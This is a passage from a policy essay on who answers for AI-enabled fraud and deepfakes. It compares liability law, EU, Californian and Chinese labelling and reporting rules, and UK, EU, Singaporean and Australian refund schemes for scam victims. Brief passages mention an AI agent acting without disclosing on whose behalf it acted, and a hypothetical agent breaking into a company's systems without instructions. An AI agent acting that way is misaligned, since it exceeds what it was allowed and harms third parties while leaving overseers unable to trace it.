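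Companies can also spread losses that would ruin a family. Nguyen and colleagues cite Justice Roger Traynor's 1944 argument, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, that manufacturers can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public. A voice service with a million paying customers could cover $10 million of fraud by charging each an extra $10 a year. The researchers propose joint and several liability for AI companies and users who failed to take reasonable care. Krook also favours strict liability offences, which require no proof of intent or carelessness, for developers where AI agents cause public harm or systemic risks.

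The main objection is that liability can't improve behaviour that a developer doesn't control. Williams and colleagues think the original developers probably can't predict or reduce the risks of every later modification. They warn that making developers responsible for those risks could lead them to restrict their models too much. The objection is much stronger for open weights than for hosted models, because a developer who gives a model away can't cut off a criminal user and has no customers to charge for insurance.

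A cautious company facing unlimited liability would probably stop publishing weights. Researchers and small businesses would lose the benefits of new open models, while fraudsters could keep using the ones they already have. Other developers might publish anonymously or from countries where victims can't easily sue.

Large penalties have already led to a lawsuit over hosted models. Since August 2026, Minnesota has been able to fine companies $500,000 for each unlawful use of a tool that makes fake nude images. xAI argues that the law restricts free speech and calculates that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that a judge declined in September to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm while its case continued.

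Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead protect some developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. To qualify, developers would volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorises and meet a higher standard of care. This would give them a clear reason to take precautions, even where a lawsuit would probably fail. But victims could lose the only defendant able to pay them, including victims of fraud, which is among the harms Ball's plan is mainly meant to address.

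A reasonable compromise would be to hold each company responsible for the precautions it could take. The German analysis is a useful model. A developer of open weights would have to use good safeguards and clean training data at the time of release, and a hosted provider would have to keep updating its checks and answer lawful requests for records. Someone who published an add-on for undressing a particular woman would clearly fail this test, although victims might not be able to find that person either. Bills pending in the US Congress could set different rules.

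A fault-based test would leave some victims without compensation. If a fraudster used a model whose developer had taken every reasonable precaution, a family like the Perkins would still bear the loss, unless a bank or platform owed them a duty of its own.

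## Regulations that depend on a known company

A regulator can sometimes act where a lawsuit would fail. It can order changes to a product before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't have to prove that a company's carelessness caused a particular family's loss. But the regulation must place a duty on someone the regulator can find.

A hypothetical case shows how much the main AI regulations depend on a known company. A man downloads an open-weight voice model, trains it further on clips of a young woman speaking, and runs it on his home computer. He uses her cloned voice to phone her parents in another country, and they send him money. Nobody learns who he is. Under these regulations, who had a duty, did they breach it, and could anyone enforce it?

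### The EU's labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) requires the provider, meaning whoever supplies an AI system under their own name, to mark the system's output in a form that software can read and to provide a way to detect the mark. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 give realistic speech in a particular person's voice as an example of content that a provider must mark. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Article 50(4) requires a deployer under the Act to tell people that a deepfake is artificial.

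Suppose the parents live in France. The easiest party to find is the model's original developer, which may be a well-known company. The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50, so a developer who gives away a complete voice-cloning program must still make the program mark its output. But the guidelines treat a bare model as a component rather than a system, and only encourage its developer to build in marks. The man downloaded a bare model, so its developer had no duty under Article 50.

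Someone else may have modified the model and offered it to the public as a ready-made app. That person would probably be the provider of a new system and would have to mark its output, but might be known only by a username. If the man modified the model himself, he might also count as a provider, because the definition can include people who put a system into service for their own use. However, it covers them only if they do so under their own name or trademark, which someone hiding his identity is unlikely to do.

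The man is more clearly a deployer under the EU AI Act, at least if he makes a living from such calls. Living abroad does not exempt him, because Article 50 covers deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will receive the output, and he dialled a French number. He never told the parents that the voice was artificial, so he breached Article 50(4). An authority could fine him up to €15 million if it knew who he was.

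Article 50 therefore places duties on the anonymous people involved but not on the known company. The parents can complain to a national authority, but it would face the same difficulty as the police. The enforcement procedure also assumes a known company. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, which enforces the Act against some large companies, must send its preliminary findings to the company concerned before deciding that there was a breach.

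A properly marked recording would not identify the man either. The European Commission explains that the marking rules concern how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects the privacy of the many people who use AI lawfully.

The exception for personal use may leave amateurs with no labelling duty. The European Commission's draft guidelines did not extend it to people who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise his policies, according to Conventus Law, but the final version exempts personal deepfakes on social media. The tool's provider must still mark personal deepfakes, including those made for a family Christmas card.

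The guidelines go further for AI agents. Providers must design them to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If MJ Rathbun had disclosed who it was acting for, Scott Shambaugh would have had a name to start from. But MJ Rathbun's operator had combined an agent program with models from several companies, so it isn't obvious who counts as the provider. An operator who wants to stay anonymous could also enter a false name.

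Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules by following a code of practice drawn up by independent experts (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June and describes it as voluntary (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Authorities will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. They expect other companies to explain how their methods compare with the code. These incentives are reasonable for a company that expects an inspection, but they give an anonymous caller no reason to sign the code.

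### California's and China's labelling rules

California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942) covers pictures, video and audio. A 2025 amendment changed its start date to 2 August 2026. The act applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. These providers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the system's output that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. A provider that breaks these rules can owe $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

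If the parents live in Sacramento, the caller is not a covered provider, because he is the only user of his modified model. The original developer might be covered if enough people use its model, but nobody can reliably count how many people run it at home.

The Act also requires the provider of a covered system to make licensees agree by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. But revoking the licence for a downloaded model does not remove the file from the man's computer.

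China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to add labels that people can notice and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the service and includes a reference number for the content. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

Under Chinese rules, services also keep more evidence about users. Since January 2023, services that generate or alter voices and faces have had to verify their users' real identities. Under the 2025 measures, a service can give a customer content without a visible or audible label if the customer accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months. If the man had used such a service, police could have asked it for a verified name. This helps in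 tracing fraud, though it has the same privacy drawbacks as any other identity check.

None of this helps parents in Shanghai if the man ran the model himself. No AI service handled his request, and he made a private phone call instead of posting the clip online. If the model never added a label, he had none to remove. Chinese authorities can block access to a foreign AI service that breaks their rules, but that would not stop a program running on his own computer.

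### Rules on reporting incidents

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. High-risk systems include certain software used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Voice cloning is not classed as high-risk, so Article 73 does not require anyone to report the call the parents received.

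The amended Article 113, as given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 for the Act, with no exception for Article 73. But the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules start, Article 73 appears to be in force but to cover almost nothing.

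Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. An ordinary voice-cloning model is very unlikely to count as one of these models.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also concentrates on powerful models, and applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A family's loss of a few thousand dollars is far below that threshold. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents,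 which is useful when a developer doesn't know about one or doesn't report it.

The table applies the test to each set of rules, with the parents living in the EU, California or China as appropriate.

| Rules | Start date | Who had a duty? | Was it breached? | Could anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(2), marking output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Whoever supplied a complete system, but not the developer of a bare model | Perhaps, by an anonymous uploader | Only after identifying the uploader |
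| EU Article 50(4), labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | The caller, if he does this for a living | Yes | Not while he is unknown |
| EU code of practice | Published 10 June 2026 | Nobody, unless they signed it | No | No |
| EU Article 73, reporting incidents | 2 August 2026, but high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Nobody | No | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Possibly the original developer, if it has over a million monthly users | Probably not | Only against a known provider |
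| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Nobody | No | No |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Probably nobody, because he made a private call | Probably not | No |

Many of these answers would be different if the man had used a large hosted voice service. The provider would have to mark the recording in the EU, and in California if the service had enough users, and regulators could fine it if it didn't. The provider could also search its records for his account. The incident-reporting rows would stay the same, because a voice-clone scam is neither a high-risk use in the EU nor a critical safety incident in California.

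The caller has also committed fraud, which is a crime in all three places, and a labelling violation would add very little to that charge. These regulations were more likely to influence companies than criminals, so his escaping them is not by itself a reason to repeal them.

### How little known companies report

Mandatory disclosure can make dangerous work safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study that found fewer injuries at US mines after their operators had to disclose safety records in financial filings. But every mine has an operator who can file the report. If no company is responsible for an AI system, nobody has to report the harm it causes.

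Companies that do answer for their systems seldom report incidents publicly either. The same researchers compared AI incidents with filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers found 1,901 incidents involving a registered company with suitable filings from both before and after the incident. The companies reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%.

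All of those 1,901 incidents involve at least one known company, so the figure does not show what happens when the deployer is unknown. It also does not measure compliance with Article 73 or SB 53, because SEC filings are meant for investors and a company may have told a safety regulator privately. But these companies have lawyers and an existing duty to publish their risks. If they describe so few incidents, there is little reason to expect voluntary reports from people who are hiding.

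The study began with 9,001 incidents, and 6,771 of them involved no SEC-registered company. Even a perfect system of SEC disclosure would therefore miss three quarters of the recorded incidents. Those 6,771 include incidents involving OpenAI and other private companies, so the responsible party is not unknown in every case.

Disclosure of fraud risks is particularly weak. In 42% of the matched incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In most of the fraud incidents, a user or another outsider had misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that victims bear the losses and that the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. A company therefore has little financial reason to warn its investors.

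One remedy is to collect reports from more people. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only the EU and China had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, before SB 53 became law. They compared nine safety-critical industries and recommend considering separate reporting channels for groups that know different things. For pesticides, information comes from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, among others, because the harm can appear far from the manufacturer.

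Collisions between birds and aircraft are an even closer comparison, since no company is responsible for the bird. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports in the database and added information to another 7% that came from other sources. Victims of voice-clone scams, their banks and their phone companies could likewise each report part of what happened, even if nobody finds the caller.

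The design would involve a trade-off between learning from accidents and holding companies to account. Learning works best when people can report without fear of punishment, but accountability may lead to fines. Wei and Heim note that few systems do both well. A bank has less to fear from reporting a stranger's scam than an AI company has from reporting its own mistake, but the bank may still keep quiet if the report could help the victim prove that bank staff ignored a warning sign.

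### Duties for businesses that regulators can find

Some newer rules apply to businesses the file passes through, or to companies that act before anyone misuses a model. California's 2025 amendment does this in three ways.

From 1 January 2027, a site that lets Californians download generative AI systems must not knowingly offer one that omits the required disclosures from its output. This rule comes closest to reaching the man with the voice model, because he had to download the model from somewhere. If large sites removed systems without disclosures, careless users would have fewer to choose from. But a site may not know that an uploader has disabled the disclosures, and determined users can move files elsewhere, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people. The disclosure rules apply mainly to systems with over a million monthly users, so it is unclear how far the site's duty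 covers an obscure modified model.

From the same date, online platforms with more than two million monthly users must check content for standard provenance data and show users what they find, and they must not knowingly remove the data. Chinese platforms already have to look for marks. They must label a post as AI-generated if its metadata confirms this, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other signs.

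The EU AI Act only encourages platforms to preserve marks and make them visible, according to the European Commission. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from deepfakes.

Platform rules could affect AI-related investment scams, many of which reach victims through social media, though they cannot stop an ordinary phone call. In the FBI's 2025 figures, these investment scams cost victims more than 100 times as much as AI-related "distress" scams. A platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement without knowing who made it, but looking for marks will catch only some of these advertisements.

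From 2028, California will also require makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders to let users attach a signed record of where a recording came from. The record could help a journalist prove that a video is genuine, but it would not help parents tell whether a live call is real.

The EU has gone further for sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act has banned supplying or using AI systems to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant for this, as well as general-purpose systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

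The European Parliament and Council list possible measures, including cleaning the training data and filtering the output. These measures should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". A filter that anyone can disable with a single setting, like the one released with the first Stable Diffusion, would probably fail this standard. Training the model further on thousands of explicit pictures looks like a significant modification, so the original provider might not be responsible for that. If people get around the safeguards, any corrections the provider must make depend partly on how it released the system, including whether the release was open-source.

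This division of responsibility is sensible, but it leaves gaps. The ban applies to AI systems, and a LoRA that reproduces one woman's face may not count as a system on its own. Its uploader may also be anonymous. The ban also doesn't cover an ordinary voice clone used to ask for bail money, even when that use is foreseeable.

Williams and colleagues set out three ways to deal with modified models. Policymakers could regulate the people who modify them, require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. They expect some rules for original developers to be necessary, and would add rules for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Focusing on original developers is more practical than supervising every hobbyist, and original developers are much easier to find. But this approach does little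 about models that developers have already released.

### Bills before the US Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

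Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

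These proposals would probably make no difference to the hypothetical voice-clone scam, because a model that copies a voice on a home computer can be far from the frontier. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help the victims of an agent that breaks into a company's systems without instructions. The provision probably wouldn't apply to a voice clone that reads out a fraudster's script, because the clone is doing what its user intended.

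An approval requirement could still matter for later generations of open-weight models. If a developer wanted to publish an advanced model with dangerous abilities, the government could block the release while there was still only one copy to control. After publication, any regulator would have the same problem as the French authority looking for an anonymous caller.

### Restrict releases, punish misuse or protect the targets

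People who accept that many culprits will stay anonymous still disagree about what the law should do. Some want to restrict risky releases, because a known company controls the model only until it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter safety thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. The 272 experts surveyed judged that developers of general-purpose AI and governing bodies had the most responsibility for addressing AI risks, while users and the public were the most vulnerable. But the experts' opinions about who should act don't show that a particular restriction would work.

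Restrictions would also deny the benefits of open release to people who would never misuse a model. Voice cloning can imitate a stranger's daughter, but it can also give a personal voice to someone with a disability, a use that the EU guidelines exempt from marking. A country that restricts its own developers also cannot stop its residents from downloading models published elsewhere.

Others would leave the technology alone and punish harmful uses. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this argument against an earlier California bill in 2024. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or guide a bomb, and said governments should regulate the application. This approach blames the person who chose to do harm, and it works reasonably well when witnesses can identify that person, as they often can in schools. It is much weaker against fraudsters abroad, because police solved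 few frauds even before voice cloning became cheap.

Lawmakers can make offenders easier to punish by banning tools that have no legitimate use. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill to criminalise AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. Under such a law, police who found the model on a suspect's computer would not have to prove that he had used it to make a particular image. They would still have to find the suspect. A general-purpose voice model has too many lawful uses for a similar ban.

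A third group would focus on protecting the people and businesses that criminals target. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. Tse and colleagues also include society's resilience among the four factors they use to judge the risk of a release, and note that defenders can run open-weight models on their own systems.

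Stronger defences work whether the voice came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a human impostor. But banks and families pay for them despite having done nothing wrong, and critics can fairly object that AI developers keep the profits. Defences can also fail. The Perkins got cash from several banks, and none of them prevented the loss.

For voice fraud, protecting the targets still looks like the most promising of the three approaches. Capable voice models have spread too widely to recall, but the money usually has to pass through a business that can delay it. Fake nudes start doing harm when they circulate, and there may be no payment to stop, so restrictions on tools made to produce them are worth having even if some copies of the tools survive. Limits on general-purpose releases are easier to justify for dangerous new abilities that no open-weight model has yet than for abilities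 that anyone can already download.

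## Ways to protect and repay victims without finding the culprit

When nobody can find the fraudster, the victim usually bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should generally bear it, because that party then has a reason to take precautions.

Suppose cloned-voice calls cost a bank's customers £2 million a year. The bank could prevent half of these losses by holding unusual payments for a day, at a cost of £300,000. The phone company could prevent a fifth of them, at a cost of £500,000. If customers bear the losses, neither company saves anything by acting. If the bank bears them, it has good reason to spend the £300,000, because doing so saves it £1 million. The phone company would have to spend £500,000 to save £400,000, so making it bear the losses instead would refund customers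 without preventing any fraud.

In practice nobody knows these costs exactly, and the cheapest precaution varies from one scam to another.

### Refunds in the UK

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer approves the payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, describes the main rules:

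- The victim's bank normally pays the refund within five business days, and the firm that received the money bears half the cost.
- The maximum mandatory refund is £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- Individuals, very small businesses and charities can claim, so a bank like Fideuram could not.
- Victims have 13 months to report the fraud.
- The scheme covers two domestic payment systems, Faster Payments and CHAPS. It excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and transfers between a customer's own accounts if the customer controls both.

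A bank can also refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, which is a much higher bar than an ordinary mistake, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. It can consider whether the customer heeded warnings, reported the scam promptly, answered questions and agreed to a police report. Banks cannot use this exception, or deduct the excess, if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

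Before the scheme, the firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, even if it had opened an account for a money mule. Splitting the bill gives both firms a reason to prevent fraud, but a weaker one than a firm would have if it paid the whole bill. In the example above, a bank that paid half the losses would save £500,000 by holding payments, which still justifies spending £300,000. If holding payments cost £600,000, it would still prevent £1 million of fraud, but the bank would lose money.

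### Results since October 2024

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible claims during the first 18 months. They closed 82% of claims within five business days.

These figures leave out claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics counted all confirmed APP fraud and found that the share refunded rose from 54% before the policy to 65% afterwards. The share ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they record cases differently. In a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025), more than a third of victims said they had received no refund, and around half of those had not tried to get one.

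It is less clear whether the scheme reduced fraud. Frontier Economics estimates that losses through Faster Payments were 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year, but UK Finance (2026), which represents the banks, reports a 19% rise in APP fraud in 2025. Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment, while UK Finance counted them by the date the bank closed the claim. Many of the investment scams in the 2025 claims probably began before the scheme did. UK Finance's figure also includes business and international payments.

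According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), APP losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026 and the number of cases by 25%. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice quickly when goods don't arrive, so the difference in dates explains less of this increase. The early fall in fraud may therefore not have lasted.

Frontier Economics had no comparison group because the policy applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence of an effect is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. One would expect this if the new liability worked, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve somewhat anyway.

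Some fraudsters also seem to have moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover. Personal losses from APP transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and estimated losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million. The cryptocurrency losses were already growing before the scheme began.

Frontier Economics puts the extra cost to firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, not counting refunds. On its main figures, the £73 million fall in fraud therefore produces a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If scams that victims had not yet reported fell at the same rate, that would add £18 million. If the policy caused the whole increase in international scams, that would subtract £39 million:

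73 + 18 − 39 − (44 to 56) = −£4 million to £8 million

Frontier Economics thinks the true result is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown. That is plausible but hard to test. The case for refunding victims is stronger than the case that the scheme prevents fraud, because a family that recovers its savings is much better off even if fraud doesn't fall.

### Careless customers and higher costs

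There is little sign so far that customers take less care when they expect a refund, as critics worry they will. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator found no upward trend. But the low figure partly reflects the difficulty of proving carelessness, as banks told Frontier Economics that this exception is hard to use. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund policy, so most were unlikely to be relying on it. This could change as awareness grows.

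Someone could also invent a scam and share the refund with the supposed fraudster. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, though a few suspect they miss many more such claims. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports that false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars in a survey by its research arm, about double the share a year earlier. This suggests that banks have some reason to investigate before they pay, although the figure does not measure abuse of the British scheme.

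Other customers probably pay for part of the refunds through higher charges or worse service. The regulator's figures show £249.6 million in refunds over 12 months, or about £4.50 for each of the UK's roughly 55 million adults, which is cheap insurance against losing one's savings. However, according to Frontier Economics, total refunds did not rise when the scheme began, because a fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate.

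The burden is heavier for some firms. At one, annual refund costs rose by the equivalent of 2.6% of revenue. Small firms could respond by refusing customers they consider risky, who might include the elderly people the scheme is supposed to protect. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence of serious market harm in the first year, but says longer-term effects remain uncertain.

### Rules in the EU, Singapore and Australia

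The European Union has agreed on a much narrower right to a refund. Under Article 59 of its new Payment Services Regulation, a consumer gets the full amount back if the fraudster impersonated the consumer's bank or payment firm. The consumer must notify the firm and the police without undue delay. The firm has 15 business days to pay after receiving the notice and the police report, according to HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook*. The rule does not cover fraud by a caller who pretends to be the victim's son, even if the voice is convincing.

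Under the EU rules, a social media platform that learns of fraudulent content and fails to remove it will also be liable to payment firms that refund the victims, as the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains. Those firms will then have a claim against a known company even if the fraudster stays anonymous, but not when the scam is a phone call.

These rules do not apply yet. A committee of the Parliament approved the final deal on 5 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), Clifford Chance expected most of the rules to apply from the first half of 2028, 21 months after they enter into force. Meanwhile, customers depend on existing law and their banks' goodwill. In a review published on 4 December 2026, the Central Bank of Ireland put losses from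 authorised payment scams at €74.8 million and called on firms to do more for victims, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*.

Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, who pays depends on whether a company failed in a specific duty. For example, banks must impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after a customer activates a new digital security token, and phone companies must filter text messages containing known malicious links. If the bank failed in a duty, it bears the whole loss. If only the phone company failed, it pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss.

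This gives companies clear instructions, unlike a general threat of liability. But the framework covers only phishing scams, in which a fraudster uses a fake website or message to steal a customer's login details and makes the payment without the customer's authority, so a parent who sends the money personally is not compensated under it.

Singapore has another measure for such parents. Since July 2025, police there have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who is about to pay a scammer and won't believe warnings. An order can initially last up to 30 days. This could save a parent's money before anyone knows who is calling, but it lets police override an adult's decision about their own savings.

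Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, passed in February 2025, is broader. It lets the government impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. A victim can seek compensation from any company that broke its duties, and an ombudsman can divide the compensation among the companies responsible. However, the duties apply only after the government designates an industry, and in late 2025 it was still consulting on designations and detailed codes.

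The Australian approach can cover more of the companies that a scam passes through, but the British one is simpler for victims because they do not have to show that a bank did anything wrong. An Australian victim may have to establish which of several companies failed, although going to an ombudsman is cheaper than suing.

### A parent sends £20,000

Suppose a woman in Leeds hears her daughter's cloned voice begging for bail money. She transfers £20,000 to an account at another British bank, discovers the fraud that evening and calls her bank. She has not been grossly negligent, and neither bank recovers the money.

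Her bank can deduct £100 and refund the remaining £19,900. The bank that received the transfer then owes her bank half, £9,950. If the woman was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder for her to resist, she gets the full £20,000 and each bank pays £10,000. She doesn't have to prove that the voice was synthetic, identify the tool or wait for an arrest.

If she had sent the money to an account in Spain or to a cryptocurrency exchange, neither bank would have had to refund her under the scheme. The scheme would not have covered the Perkins' bitcoin payment either. According to Which? (2026), a British consumer group, it also excludes transfers between accounts at the same bank. Whether the scheme covers her can therefore depend on where the fraudster opened an account.

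In the United States, a mother who sent the same amount would normally bear the whole loss. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects customers when someone else moves their money without permission. If a thief uses a stolen card and the customer reports the theft within two business days, the customer usually loses no more than $50. But a transfer the mother makes herself counts as authorised, even if a criminal lied to her about the reason. The Act also generally excludes bank wires, which fall under state commercial law.

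Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2024 to extend the Act to payments made under deception, but the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Banks can still refund customers voluntarily. Since 2023, banks in the Zelle payment network have refunded victims of some impostor scams, mainly those in which the caller claimed to represent a bank, a business or the government, so someone deceived by a caller posing as their daughter may not qualify.

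American victims sometimes recover their money. The recovery rate is 22 percentage points higher for those who report to their bank than for those who report elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026). The figures appear to come from PYMNTS Intelligence's *Fraud's Loyalty Tax* (2026), a survey of 9,524 US consumers. This is a good reason to call the bank first, but it doesn't mean the mother has a 42% chance, because people may be more likely to contact their bank when they paid in a way it can reverse, such as by card.

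| How the parent pays | Parent's loss | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transfer to another British bank | Up to £100 | The two banks, equally |
| UK, transfer abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange | £20,000 | Nobody, unless the bank volunteers |
| EU, once the new rules apply | Probably £20,000 | Nobody, because the caller did not pose as the bank |
| Singapore | £20,000 | Nobody, because the parent made the payment |
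| Australia, once the duties apply | Depends on the case | Any bank, phone company or platform that broke a duty |
| US, bank transfer or wire | £20,000 | Nobody, unless the bank volunteers |

The table assumes that nobody recovers the money from the fraudster's account.

### Less pressure on AI developers

None of these schemes requires a voice-cloning company to pay, even if it let the fraudster copy the daughter's voice by ticking a box. A victim who gets a refund also has less reason to sue the company. The bank might try to recover its costs, but it would find it as hard as the victim would to prove which tool the fraudster used.

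British banks make a similar complaint about platforms and phone companies. Business Quarter reports that in the first half of 2026, 58% of APP fraud cases started online and 16% started with a call or text, and that each group accounted for 33% of losses. That works out to an average loss of about £4,700 for phone and text scams and £1,300 for online ones. UK Finance wants technology and phone companies to do more to prevent fraud and perhaps contribute to the cost.

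Deciding how much they should pay is difficult. Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) cites a British report that distinguishes carrying out a fraud from enabling it, and concludes that a fair division is hard to establish. Better data would help, and the Payment Systems Regulator promised in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* that at the end of 2026 it would publish figures on which platforms fraudsters use.

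Lawmakers could extend the EU's rule for platforms to hosted AI services. If a bank told a voice service that a fraudster was using a particular account and the service did nothing, the service could have to reimburse the bank for later refunds linked to that account. This would encourage quick action without making careful companies pay for frauds they couldn't have known about. It wouldn't cover open-weight models run on home computers, where banks are probably better placed than the developer to prevent the loss.

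### Removing intimate deepfakes

Victims of fake nude pictures may care more about stopping their spread than about money, which cannot undo the harm. The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images of identifiable people published without their consent, including deepfakes, when a victim asks, regardless of who made or posted them. The Act also made knowingly publishing such images a federal crime, but prosecutors still need to find the person who published them.

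Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. A victim, or someone acting for them, must identify the image, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and provide a signature and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. It doesn't have to wait for a court order or a police investigation.

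The Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the removal duty since that date and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The duty began too late to help the people in the sexualised Grok images of late December 2025. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well platforms comply.

A victim also has to find the pictures and report them to each platform. Software can easily find exact copies, but a search for "identical" pictures may miss one that has been cropped or recoloured. The Act covers public sites and apps that mainly host users' content and excludes email. A LoRA that reproduces a woman's face is not itself an intimate image, so she probably can't use the Act to remove it. The Act also doesn't cover a voice clone used to ask for money.

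Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that the Act encourages platforms to remove lawful posts. A platform risks a penalty if it refuses a valid request, but has no liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. If the penalty is $50,000 and the regulator catches every mistake, refusing a request with a 1% chance of being valid has an expected cost of $500. Many platforms would find it cheaper to delete the post than to pay someone to investigate.

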